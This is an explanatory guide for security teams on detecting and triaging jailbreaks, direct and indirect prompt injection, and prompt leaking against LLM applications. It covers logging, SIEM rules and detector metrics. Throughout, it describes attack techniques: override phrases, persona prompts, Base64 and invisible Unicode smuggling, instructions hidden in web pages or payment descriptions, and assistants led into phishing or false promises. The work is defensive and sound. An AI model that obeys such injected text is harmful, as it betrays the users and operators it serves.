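# Detecting and triaging attempts to bypass the policies of large language model applications

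## What a policy bypass attempt is and how it reaches a security team

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a passage of text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece (a token) at a time. Organisations use these models to build applications such as customer assistants, document search tools and agents that can act in other systems. Each application has rules. Some come from the company that trained the model, such as a rule against explaining how to make weapons. Others come from the operator, the organisation that runs the application, which may want it to discuss only the operator's products. A policy bypass attempt is an input meant to make the application do or reveal something these rules forbid, whether or not it succeeds.

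Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* (April 2026) collects some public cases. In late 2023, a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website told the sales bot to agree with every statement, then got it to promise to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar. Other reported cases probably never happened. Viral posts claimed that McDonald's support assistant would debug Python code for anyone who asked, but an internal investigation found no evidence of this, according to a source familiar with the matter, and the screenshots appear to be fake. A company that keeps no record of what its assistant wrote cannot tell whether a reported bypass happened.

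### One request through a shop's assistant

A hypothetical online shop has an assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. The assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, in 2,000 sessions of five requests each. Ten of those requests, making up two whole sessions, are bypass attempts.

A customer tells a shop's assistant that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The application puts a system prompt, which the customer never sees, in front of this message. In it, the shop sets out the assistant's purpose and limits. The assistant may discuss only the shop's goods, may refund only orders delivered in the last 30 days, and must not show anyone another customer's data. A guardrail, a filter or classifier that runs alongside the model, checks the customer's message and blocks it or lets it through. The application then searches the shop's pages and adds what it finds to the model's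 input, in this case the returns policy and the kettle's product page with its reviews.

The model receives all of this as one long text. It cannot open the order database itself, but it can write a tool call, which is a short structured request that the application's ordinary code carries out, such as looking up an order. The code adds the result to the text and the model continues from there, perhaps with a second call to issue the refund. Finally, the model writes an answer, which another guardrail may check before the customer reads it.

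Hostile text can enter this chain through the message box or through anything the application fetches, such as a review, an outside seller's description, or a delivery note stored in the order record and returned by the lookup tool. The damage appears later, in the tool calls and the answer. Outsiders cannot normally write to the system prompt, but some want to read it because it lists the restrictions they have to bypass. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, calls this prompt leaking.

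### Who writes the hostile text, and who is harmed

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model ignore its safety rules, for example by asking for a poison recipe as part of a story. If this works, the user gets what they asked for, and any harm falls on other people and on the business whose name appears with the answer.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the application's own instructions. For example, a customer could cost a shop money by telling its assistant that a new policy has abolished the 30-day refund limit and that it must now refund an order from last year.

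In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a document, web page, email or tool result that the model later reads on the user's behalf. For example, a product review might tell the assistant to send shoppers to a fake payment page. A customer who asks about the product triggers the attack without doing anything wrong, and is also its victim. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a case that a security firm found while testing a bank's assistant. The attacker only had to send the target a two-cent transfer with instructions in its description field. When the account holder later asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read that description along with the others and could end up delivering a phishing message in the bank's own app. This is the firm's account of its own work, but the attack it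 describes requires no unusual technique.

The account behind the session belongs to the suspect after a jailbreak or a direct injection, but to the victim after an indirect injection. Investigators who lock the account after an indirect injection therefore punish the wrong person.

One application can face several kinds of bypass attempt at once. Users got Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus to answer questions unrelated to shopping, which is direct injection in the terms above, and researchers got it to list places to acquire dangerous chemicals, which is closer to a jailbreak. Fast Company calls both prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined that term, reserves it for mixing trusted and untrusted content in one context. He classes directly tricking a model into doing something embarrassing as jailbreaking. *AI Insights* distinguishes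 the two by the attacker's goal. It defines jailbreaking as targeting the model's ethical constraints and safety mechanisms, and injection as seeking data or behaviour to which the user has no right. Before comparing counts from two products, a security team should find out which definitions each product uses.

### Why prevention leaves something to monitor

Web developers have largely solved a problem that looks similar. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, the visitor can type SQL where a name should go, and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the value separately, so the database cannot interpret the value as a command.

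Language models have no equivalent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It predicts the next token from the text so far, so it receives the shop's rule about refunds and the review that contradicts it as the same kind of input. Researchers are training models to give instructions priority, marking retrieved text as data, and building detectors for injection attempts. David C lists all of this as active work, but objects that each of these partial remedies imposes a distinction on a technology that does not contain it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and that the system's owner has to manage it as a residual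 risk, one that remains after protective measures are in place.

The "may" should stay in that sentence because the argument is based on how current models work. It does not prove the claim for all future models, and it gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed.

David C puts design before monitoring. He likens the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party can trick into acting on its behalf, and advises designers to constrain it with ordinary code. If the shop's refund tool itself rejects every order older than 30 days, no wording in the chat can get around the limit. But such code can enforce only rules that can be stated exactly. It does not stop the assistant from promising a discount that does not exist or passing on a link from a poisoned review. For the remaining risks, he recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially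 including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. He adds that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls could reveal them early.

### From event to incident

The people who act on those logs usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. They use terms that predate language models. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident response guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, so every step of the kettle conversation is an event.

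The application logs each event. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects these logs, along with those from the shop's other systems, and runs detection rules over them. A rule states a condition, such as the guardrail flagging a message and the model still calling the refund tool in the same request. When the condition is met, the SIEM raises an alert. An analyst then triages the alert, which means reviewing it for the first time to decide whether it is real, how urgent it is and who handles it.

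People still do most of this last step. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found that analysts judged alerts using their experience and their knowledge of the organisation and its network. The study opens with the 2013 attack on the US retailer Target, in which attackers broke in to steal card data. A newly installed tool detected their malware, and the SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to the one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

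An alert that isn't dismissed during triage may turn out to be an incident. Nelson and colleagues use a definition from US federal law that covers harm to information and systems, as well as violations, or imminent threats of violation, of security policies or acceptable use policies. So a customer who persuades the assistant to break its rules can cause an incident even if no data leaks. Each organisation has to decide whether a clumsy attempt that failed at once also counts as an "imminent threat".

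That decision depends on distinguishing three findings that a careless rule can conflate: an attempt, a blocked attempt and a successful bypass. The customer's message about the abolished 30-day limit establishes an attempt. To establish that something blocked it, the analyst needs a guardrail verdict, an error from the refund tool or a refusal from the model itself. Only the model's answer or the refund tool's record of the payment can establish a bypass. The absence of a block is weak evidence of a bypass, because the model may have answered the ordinary part of the message and ignored the rest.

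The follow-up work also differs. A blocked attempt may need only a note on the account, while a successful one means recovering the refund, closing the gap and looking for other customers who found it. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for detecting network intrusions, found that rules which don't distinguish successful from unsuccessful malicious actions create significantly more work for SOC analysts, and the same is probably true of rules for chat logs.

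Successful attacks can be a tiny part of what a SOC sees. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted the network alerts of a US supercomputing centre by cause. Failed attacks accounted for 27.37% of the alerts, and attacks that compromised a system or did damage accounted for 0.01%.

### Counting what a detector gets right

Suppose a rule at the shop flags 48 of the 10,000 requests one day, and someone afterwards reads every request to see what it really was.

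| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass attempts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
| All requests | 48 | 9,952 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of real attempts that the detector flags, is 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attempts, is 8 of 48, or about 17%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless events that the detector flags, is 40 of 9,990, or 0.4%. The same 40 false alerts lower precision far more than they raise the false positive rate, because harmless events outnumber real attempts by 999 to one.

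People often confuse these figures, mostly by changing the denominator without saying so. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the alarms were false positives. That is a share of alarms, the complement of precision, and not a false positive rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) prefers a different figure, false positives as a share of all samples, because it gives the number to expect from the total volume. At the shop, that share is 40 in 10,000, almost the same as the false positive rate because attempts are so rare. In a test set where half the samples are attacks, it would be half the false positive rate.

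Suppose 28 of the 40 mistakes came from ordinary customers, one of whom had written "ignore my previous message, I found the order number". These are false positives, because the rule is meant to detect attempts to override instructions and these customers were not attempting that. The other 12 came from the shop's own testers, who had approval to attack the assistant that day. These are benign triggers, because the rule matched what it should but the event had a legitimate explanation. The table puts them in the harmless row because no real attacker was involved. That is the right choice for estimating how much of the analysts' time goes on real attempts, but it understates the rule's precision. Moving the 12 tests to the row above raises precision from 17% to 42%.

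Alahmadi and colleagues took the term "benign trigger" from one of their interviewees and argue that most of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers. The distinction is not always clear, even in their paper. One analyst described a customer who sells a "drop table", apparently a folding table. Every sale sets off the alarm for SQL injection, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. They present this as a benign trigger, but by the definitions above it is a false positive, since nobody sent the database a command.

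Commercial products are also inconsistent about whether expected activity counts as a false positive. Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, gives analysts separate reasons for closing a case as "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected" and "False Positive, incorrect alert logic". Yet Microsoft's instructions for handling false positives in Sentinel list intentional security scanning from known addresses as a common scenario. A team that wants to measure how well its rules work has to choose one convention and apply it to every closed case.

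The choice can affect a large part of the total. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues attributed 49% of the alerts to benign triggers, and 38% of those to penetration tests, in which outside specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The researchers had to go through each type of alert by hand with two of the centre's analysts, because the SOC had not documented all the legitimate causes. Even then, nearly a quarter of the alerts remained unexplained.

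## Collecting the logs that detection needs

The shop's web server already logs a line for every message a customer sends, with the time, the customer's network address, the browser, the page, the size of the reply and a status code, usually 200 for "OK". Web servers do not normally log the body of a request, which contains the chat text, so a refund for a broken kettle, a refused request for a poison recipe and a successful bypass can all produce the same kind of line. The line also does not show the model calls, searches and tool calls that the message triggered.

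Other security tools have the same gap. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems* (Alshammari and Alsaleh, 2026) points out that firewalls and conventional intrusion detection systems were not designed to inspect what a prompt means, and that a SIEM cannot correlate LLM activity with other events until some component sends it records of that activity. The web log is still worth keeping for its addresses and timing, but the shop has to log the rest itself.

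### One event, field by field

Suppose the customer who claims a new policy abolished the 30-day limit asks for a refund on last year's order. A useful record of that request might look like this.

| Field | Value in this event | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 UTC | When did it happen, and what came just before? |
| Request ID | r-7f31 | Which entries in other logs belong to it? |
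| User | u-4c9e (a pseudonym) | Whose account was it? |
| Source address | 203.0.113.25 | Where did the connection come from? |
| Session | s-1188, third request | What else did this conversation contain? |
| Model and version | shop-model, August 2026 release | Which model produced this behaviour? |
| System prompt version | 14 | Which rules applied at the time? |
| Prompt | link to a protected store | What did the customer write? |
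| Answer | link to a protected store | What did the assistant promise or reveal? |
| Guardrail | flagged as prompt injection, let through | Did a filter flag the text, as what, and did it block it? |
| Refusal flag | no | Did the model decline? |
| Sources retrieved | returns policy, version 9 | What outside text did the model receive? |
| Tool calls | look up order 20817: delivered 14 September 2025; refund order 20817: error, older than 30 days | What did the assistant do, and did it work? |
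| Tokens | 2,310 in, 142 out | Is the request unusually long or expensive? |

An analyst can tell from this record, without opening the conversation, that the refund did not go through. The model didn't refuse and the guardrail let the message pass, so only the refund tool's check stopped the payment. The assistant may still have told the customer that the money was on its way, and the analyst would have to read its answer to find out.

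Many refusals are written as ordinary prose, so the application has to set the refusal flag by running a phrase match or a small classifier over the answers. The flag will sometimes be wrong.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, is working on standard names for most of these fields. As of April 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covered the conversation ID, the model requested and the model that answered, token counts, retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Shared names make it easier to change model supplier without rewriting every detection rule. But the conventions had no model-call attributes for a guardrail verdict, a refusal or the end user, so the shop would have to add its own. The names could also still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a vendor's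 overview, that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that they were still marked as in development in August, with no official release.

A team that adopts the conventions unchanged can lose evidence in three places. First, OpenTelemetry asks for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. An outsider who planted instructions in a review can remove them the next day, and the identifier will then point to harmless text, so the shop should also keep a copy of the review or its version number. Second, the field for a tool's result applies only to successful calls, and a failed call gets a general error type. David C expected failed tool calls to give early warning of an attack, so the specific reason for the failure ("older than 30 days") should have its own field. Third, application code often runs tools directly, and automatic logging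 may miss those calls, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to record them by hand.

### Where to collect

The shop can collect these fields in four places. One is a gateway, a server that relays model calls from all of an organisation's applications.

| Collection point | What it can record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Signed-in user, session, retrieved text, tool calls and their results | Whatever its developers forgot to log |
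| Gateway | Inputs and outputs of every application behind it, in one format | The person, unless the application passes on an identifier; calls that go around the gateway |
| Provider's log | Inputs and outputs of each model call, and the service that made it | The person and the session; errors inside the shop's own tools |
| Guardrail service | Verdict, category and the text it checked | Text that nobody sent to it; what the model and tools did next |

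Alshammari and Alsaleh collect logs with gateway software that intercepts web traffic to and from the model. The logs include the session, the timing, a refusal flag, tool calls, the source of retrieved text and scores from other detectors. They accept losing up to 0.01% of events, which would be one request a day at the shop.

For the shop's assistant, the application is the best main source of logs because it has the user, the session and the tools in one place. The provider's log is a useful second source because it doesn't depend on the shop's developers remembering to log each call. A model call that appears in the provider's log but not in the application's points to a gap in the application's logging.

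Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log for Amazon Bedrock, the service through which AWS offers models from several companies. The log records full requests and responses with the time, the model, the calling identity and token counts, but it is off by default. When turned on, it covers only the account's calls in one region that go through the bedrock-runtime endpoint. Another endpoint, bedrock-mantle, offers the same programming interfaces, so the assistant keeps working if a developer switches to it, but the log does not currently capture those calls.

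Each Bedrock log entry holds up to 100 KB of input and 100 KB of output. Bedrock puts anything larger in a separate file in S3, Amazon's file storage, and leaves a reference in the entry, so a rule that searches only the entries will miss instructions buried in a very long document. Checks by Bedrock's guardrails appear in CloudTrail, the log of activity in an AWS account, only after the customer selects guardrail events for recording, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*.

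Microsoft divides the work among three product families. Purview handles compliance and keeps the audit log, Defender raises threat alerts, and Sentinel is the SIEM. In June 2026 the company published *See What Happened*, a playbook for investigators that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and AI services on its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's introduction to the playbook, investigators first establish who used the system, when, and which service was involved, then which resources it accessed, and only then weigh the detection signals against that background.

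According to TechInformed's account of the playbook, Copilot activity goes into Purview's audit log, security signals pass through Defender, and Sentinel correlates the two. Microsoft's description of the audit records lists the user, the time, the place and references to the files or messages that Copilot accessed. The playbook states that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text," so investigators who need the full text have to use eDiscovery, Purview's search tool for legal and internal investigations, or DSPM for AI, its AI data security tool.

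For a custom assistant on Azure, TechInformed explains, Defender's alerts appear in one Sentinel table, SecurityAlert, and administrative actions in another, AzureActivity. The playbook joins the two over a one-hour window. If Defender reports credentials in a model's answer and somebody then lists the service's access keys, an intruder may already be using the leaked credentials. The playbook treats a "JailbreakDetected" mark as a possible jailbreak that still needs confirming. It treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour only as a reason to check, because heavy users, automated workflows and tests produce similar numbers.

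An organisation whose assistant isn't made by Microsoft may need to turn on logging for it in Purview. According to Microsoft's documentation in 2025, this logging was off by default and charged by the number of records, which were kept for 180 days.

### When every call comes from the same account

Customers sign in to the shop, but the application calls the model under a single service identity, so Bedrock's log records that identity for every call. AWS's sample query for totaling usage by caller would return one row for all 2,000 of the day's sessions. An analyst who found the refund message in the log would know which application sent it but not which customer wrote it. Blocking that identity would shut down the assistant for every customer.

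Microsoft describes the same problem on Azure, where most AI calls come from a web application, server or gateway, so investigators lack the context to identify the end user. This difficulty predates chatbots. *Who's Really Calling?*, an August 2026 presentation from the security training organisation SANS, covers Azure logs in which a person, a script and an application acting on someone's behalf look much alike.

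The application can fix this by sending an identifier with each model call. Azure OpenAI accepts an optional UserSecurityContext object, and Microsoft recommends filling in at least the user's ID and source address. Defender copies these details into its alerts, so an analyst can block one user or find other alerts about the same person. On Bedrock, the obvious place for the identifier is requestMetadata, an optional set of tags and the only field in the log that the caller supplies. AWS's example uses it for a team name and an environment, but a session ID and a pseudonym for the user would help an investigator more.

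This fix can fail silently, because if a developer misspells a field name, the Azure call still succeeds but the next alert has no user in it. The identifier has to come from the signed-in session on the shop's server. If the application copies it from data the browser sends, an attacker can substitute another customer's ID. Omitting the identifier also leaves a call outside Purview's data security policies, which Microsoft supports for Azure AI only on calls that carry user context. Calls without it still appear in Purview's audit and activity views.

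Logs cannot include a user identifier when nobody has signed in. According to TechInformed, the playbook includes queries that find agents with no user authentication, and a warning that their activity may be harder to attribute to a named user. A shop that lets visitors chat before they sign in has the same problem. It can record a session ID and a network address, which will usually link the messages of one conversation but may not identify the person. One remedy is to require a sign-in before the assistant can look up an order or issue a refund.

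### How much of the conversation to keep

Customers type card numbers, passwords and medical reasons for returns into the chat box, and a shop won't want these in its logs. The model's full input also includes the order records and addresses that the lookup tool returned. A complete log therefore copies part of the customer database, and unless the log has its own access rules, more people may have access to it than to the database.

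Leaving the text out of the logs also has a drawback. Microsoft argues that prompts and answers are often the earliest sign of a new kind of attack, before anyone has written a rule for it, and that they can show when an agent stopped following its user and began following instructions in a retrieved document. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it sells monitoring products, but the refund example supports it, since the metadata showed that the payment failed but not what the assistant had promised.

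OpenTelemetry sets out three options for recording instructions, prompts and answers. By default, its tools should record none of them. Developers can choose to record them alongside the other log fields, which suits testing before launch or storage that already meets privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store and putting only a reference in the log, as in the sample event. The store can then have its own access controls and a record of who opened what. SOC analysts can triage many alerts from the metadata and open the text only when a case needs it.

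This last arrangement seems right for the shop, provided that an analyst on the night shift can get access without waiting for morning. OpenTelemetry also provides for a step that can change the text before storage, so the shop could replace card numbers and passwords with placeholders. It should not strip out everything that looks personal, because if every order number becomes the same placeholder, nobody can check whether the assistant showed one customer another customer's order. Replacing each order number with its own consistent substitute preserves that evidence.

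Sampling is a poor way to reduce log volume. A small share of requests is often enough for engineers to monitor slow responses, but the shop gets only ten bypass attempts a day, and a 1% sample would include one every ten days on average. The shop should keep the metadata for every request and save space on the text instead.

Pseudonyms let analysts follow an account without knowing whose it is. Alshammari and Alsaleh create theirs by hashing identifiers with a function that always gives the same output for the same input and is hard to reverse. A plain hash offers little protection for customer numbers, because anyone with the log can hash every possible number and compare the results. Adding a secret key, held outside the SOC, prevents this. Changing the key each month would protect customers further, but it would also give each person a new pseudonym, so a slow series of attempts by one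 person would look like the work of several. Pseudonyms also don't hide names that customers type into the chat.

The shop also has to decide how long to keep the text. Prowler, a cloud security tool that checks whether Bedrock logging is on, recommends encrypting the logs, letting as few people as possible read them, and setting a retention policy. A short retention period limits the damage if somebody steals the log. But an instruction planted in a product review can go unnoticed for months, and by then the shop may have deleted the conversations it affected. As a compromise, the shop could, for example, keep metadata for a year and text for a month, and keep the text of any session under investigation for longer. The law may require different periods.

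If the users are employees, the log also records staff behaviour. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* notes that Purview's Communication Compliance feature lets an organisation monitor Copilot conversations, flag or block risky behaviour and route it to reviewers. The same feature would let an employer read a worker's questions about sick leave or a draft complaint about a manager. An organisation that collects prompts to catch injection attacks should put that purpose in writing, tell its staff, and deny line managers access to the logs. Employees who think their boss reads every prompt may also switch to a personal chatbot, which the SOC cannot monitor.

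### Testing the whole path

Detection rules run on these records, so a break anywhere between the chat window and the SIEM stops the alerts. An empty alert list can therefore mean either that no attacks occurred or that the records aren't reaching the SIEM. A team can test for this by sending a harmless prompt that should trigger a rule and checking that an alert reaches an analyst.

In *Defender for AI services*, Swift (2025), who works at Microsoft, describes a ready-made test for Azure. The test is a notebook (a document containing code that the reader can run) called DfAI-Eval.ipynb. It simulates a jailbreak attempt, a phishing link and a suspicious user agent (the text with which a program identifies itself to a server). Each should produce its own type of Defender alert. Swift compares the notebook to the EICAR test, a harmless file that antivirus products deliberately detect so that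 people can check the products are working.

Such a test can reveal missing alerts, as one user reported on a Microsoft forum. In *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts*, Bansal (2026) describes turning on Defender's AI protection and sending known jailbreak prompts to an Azure model in the UAE North region. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's guardrail against jailbreaks and injection, blocked the prompts, but Defender still showed no alert after several days of testing. The report is unverified and the thread confirms no cause, so it cannot show that Defender has a fault.

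A Microsoft moderator suggested checking that the right plan was on, Defender supported the resource, enough time had passed and no filter was hiding the alerts. The moderator added that blocked activity may not always create an alert. This fits poorly with TechInformed's account of the playbook, in which jailbreak alerts cover both blocked and detected attempts. According to an automatically generated reply in the same thread, there was no documented way to simulate these alerts, although Swift had described the notebook four months earlier.

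The notebook in Swift's workshop runs in a sandbox, a separate environment for experiments, so a successful run doesn't prove that the live assistant has the right settings. To test the whole path, staff should also use a marked test account to ask the shop's live chat for a refund on a dummy order that is too old. They can then follow the request ID through the application's log, the guardrail's verdict, the provider's log and the SIEM to the analyst's queue, and note how long the alert took. They should check that the alert names the test account, since a misspelled user field would show up here. Staff should repeat the test after any change of model, endpoint, guardrail or log format, and analysts should close the resulting alert as a benign trigger so that it doesn't count against the rule.

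## Indicators in the text of prompts and retrieved documents

Analysts can look for bypass attempts most directly in the text that the model received, including the customer's message, the reviews and pages that the application retrieved, and the results of tool calls. An attacker has to steer the model with words, and certain kinds of wording recur. Each kind is an indicator, an observable fact in the logs that makes it more likely that an attempt occurred. Each also appears in harmless text, so a match is a reason to investigate but not proof of an attempt.

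### What attackers write

Many attackers tell the model to disregard its instructions. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a test collection for detectors, puts 29% of its 18,363 attack prompts in this group, the largest of six. That share describes the datasets Shire and Kim assembled and may not match live traffic. The wording is suspicious because ordinary customers have no reason to mention instructions they can't see. But customers sometimes correct themselves, and "ignore my previous message" looks much like the attack, so an analyst has to check whether the writer is cancelling their own words or the shop's instructions.

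In prompt leaking, the user tries to learn the assistant's restrictions by asking it to repeat, translate or summarise its hidden system prompt, or to list the subjects it must avoid. A customer who asks "What are your rules on returns?" may sound similar, but only wants the returns policy.

Some messages claim special authority. The writer may claim to be the shop's manager or a developer running a test, or to have news of a policy that abolished the 30-day limit. The model cannot check these claims, so an attacker loses nothing by making them. They also don't require a suspicious command, and 24% of Shire and Kim's attack prompts build a false context without an explicit override. Honest customers make such claims too, for example that someone on the phone approved their refund. The shop can often verify this by checking for a note on the order.

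A persona prompt asks the model to play a character who has no rules. According to *AI Insights*, this is among the first things attackers try when they assess a system. In a related attack, the user pastes an invented conversation into a single message to persuade the model to drop its limits. Microsoft lists this among the attacks that Prompt Shields recognises. Role-play has many harmless uses, and Splunk warns of false positives from fiction writers, game developers and educators. The request to abandon rules matters more than the character, since a parent may want a birthday message in a pirate's voice, and a customer with a complaint may paste a real transcript of an earlier chat.

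Encoded text appears in the log as a long run of letters and digits where a sentence should be. Base64 rewrites any data using 64 ordinary characters, so a filter that searches for forbidden words finds none, although the model may be able to decode the text. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes users asking the model to encode its answer to get it past an output filter. Customers often paste harmless encoded strings, in tracking links and error messages. Decoding a string usually shows whether it is harmless.

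Attackers can also write prompts in invisible text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of "tag" characters from U+E0000 to U+E007F. According to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, they were originally meant to mark the language of a text without showing anything on screen. An attacker can use them to spell out whole sentences that the model receives but a person does not see. Several hundred tag characters are abnormal, but a few after a flag emoji are not, because some emoji, including the Scottish flag, legitimately contain them. To see the hidden text, analysts need a log viewer that displays character codes.

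Attackers also hide instructions in web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found about 70% of the injected instructions they confirmed in parts of a page that browsers do not render, such as headers and comments. Others were in tiny type or in the colour of the background. Legitimate pages often contain hidden text too, for example in menus that open on a click. If the application converts a page to plain text before logging it, the log no longer shows which text was hidden.

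Finally, an instruction can be suspicious because of where it appears. A product review should describe the product, so a sentence that orders the assistant to recommend another seller is out of place, even if it is polite. But manuals, recipes and returns policies consist largely of instructions. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a small classifier from Meta flagged 69% of the harmless retrieved texts. The classifier was given each text without the user's question, and without that context, how-to instructions resembled injected ones. A command addressed to an AI system is therefore a better indicator than one addressed to a human reader.

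### Matching phrases

The simplest way to find these indicators is to search the text for a list of phrases and patterns. A pattern can cover several wordings, for example "ignore" followed by "previous", "all" or "prior" and then "instructions". *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a rule engine that first normalises the text. It converts variant Unicode characters to standard ones, collapses extra spaces and decodes Base64, so that text disguised in these ways still matches. The engine then looks for three groups of patterns: overrides, role changes and requests for the system prompt. A team that normalises text should do so on a copy and keep the original, because normalising can erase odd characters that are themselves evidence.

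Phrase rules take very little compute to run, but their matches can take people a long time to review. Khodayari and colleagues searched pages from 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases, after rejecting classifiers because they would need too much compute at that scale. The searches returned 31,206 matches, and review confirmed 15,387 of them, or 49%, as instructions to an AI system. The rest included tutorials, program code and news articles about prompt injection. When Google scanned public web pages in 2026, most of its matches were harmless, so it had its Gemini model judge their intent before people reviewed them.

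Phrase rules also miss many attacks. Shire and Kim wrote a set of rules covering overrides, system prompt requests, personas and encoding, and ran it on their test data without adjusting it. It raised almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts but caught only 3.5% of the attacks. It also flagged 337 (23%) of 1,472 harmless prompts chosen for discussing security and related subjects. Such prompts would be rare at a shop but common at a company whose staff write about security.

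A more elaborate engine can detect some families of attack better than others. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), an engine that relies largely on patterns caught 22 of 30 reworded injections in business documents. It found all six attempts to extract data but only three of six overrides and one of six requests for the system prompt. Six cases per family are too few for reliable rates.

Badly chosen patterns can be both too broad and too narrow. Splunk's *Detection*, an experimental rule for Copilot prompts, selects prompts that contain any of six strings and gives each prompt a score. Any prompt containing "ignore" scores 3, above the cut-off of 2, so the rule flags an employee's question about which emails to ignore. A request to "pretend you are" someone without rules scores only 1, so the rule does not flag it unless it also contains one of a few other strings, such as "amoral". Splunk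 leaves the rule off by default. When a customer turns it on, a match adds 20 points to the user's risk score and does not directly raise an alert, which is sensible for such weak evidence.

### Measuring similarity to known attacks

Similarity search can find an attack that uses none of the listed phrases. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector compares a new text's list with those of stored attacks, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower as they diverge.

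*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) combines this with phrase rules. The detector compares each retrieved document with eight example sentences and keeps the highest similarity, m. It also checks ten patterns and sets r to 1 if any of them matches, or to 0 if none does. The score is

s = 0.5r + 0.5m

The combined score can still rank a tutorial above an attack, because half of the score depends on the phrase list. If both documents have a similarity of 0.8, a reworded attack that matches no listed phrase scores 0.4, while a tutorial that quotes one scores 0.9.

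For each text, the detector computes one embedding and makes a few comparisons. An application that searches by meaning already computes embeddings for its documents and can reuse them if the examples were embedded with the same model, as they were here. Somebody has to keep the examples up to date, because an attack unlike all of them gets a low similarity. The eight sentences in this case paraphrase the five kinds of attack used in the paper's own tests, so those tests are weak evidence of how well the detector catches unfamiliar attacks. One hostile sentence barely changes the embedding of a long product page, so the detector should compare the page piece by piece.

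### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless, and then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. It can detect combinations of features that nobody thought to write a rule for.

A classifier that detects attacks need not be large. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) describes one that looks for short sequences of characters, adds up a learned weight for each, and takes less than a millisecond. On 524 held-out cases, it caught 96% of the attacks. The 22-million-parameter version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 44% and typically took 49 milliseconds. The comparison favours Corll's classifier because Corll curated the training examples and the test cases under the same rules. Corll's classifier still has trouble telling an attack from a text that quotes one.

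Results for the same classifier vary widely between tests. Shire and Kim found that ProtectAI's public classifier caught 86% of their attacks at its default setting. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), it caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts. Deepset's classifier, built on the same underlying model, caught 99.8% of attacks there but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. A supplier's recall figure is therefore a poor guide to the results a shop will get, and the shop should test any classifier on its own chats and reviews before relying on it.

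Some teams ask a general language model to judge the text. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested four versions of the question, and the share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection. This method requires an extra model call for every text. Corll also objects that a detector that follows instructions can be manipulated through the text it is checking.

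### Moving the threshold

A classifier produces an alert only when its score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes some false positives, but it also misses real attempts that scored just above the old threshold. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *PromptShield* for a detector they had trained on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model.

| False positive rate | Recall | False alerts per 10,000 harmless requests |
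|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 10 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 5 |

If these rates held at the shop, moving from the first row to the third would spare the analysts about 90 false alerts a day but lose alerts on about three of the ten real attempts. The shop can partly make up for this by logging every score and raising alerts only on the high ones, so that an analyst already looking at a session can see its weaker signals.

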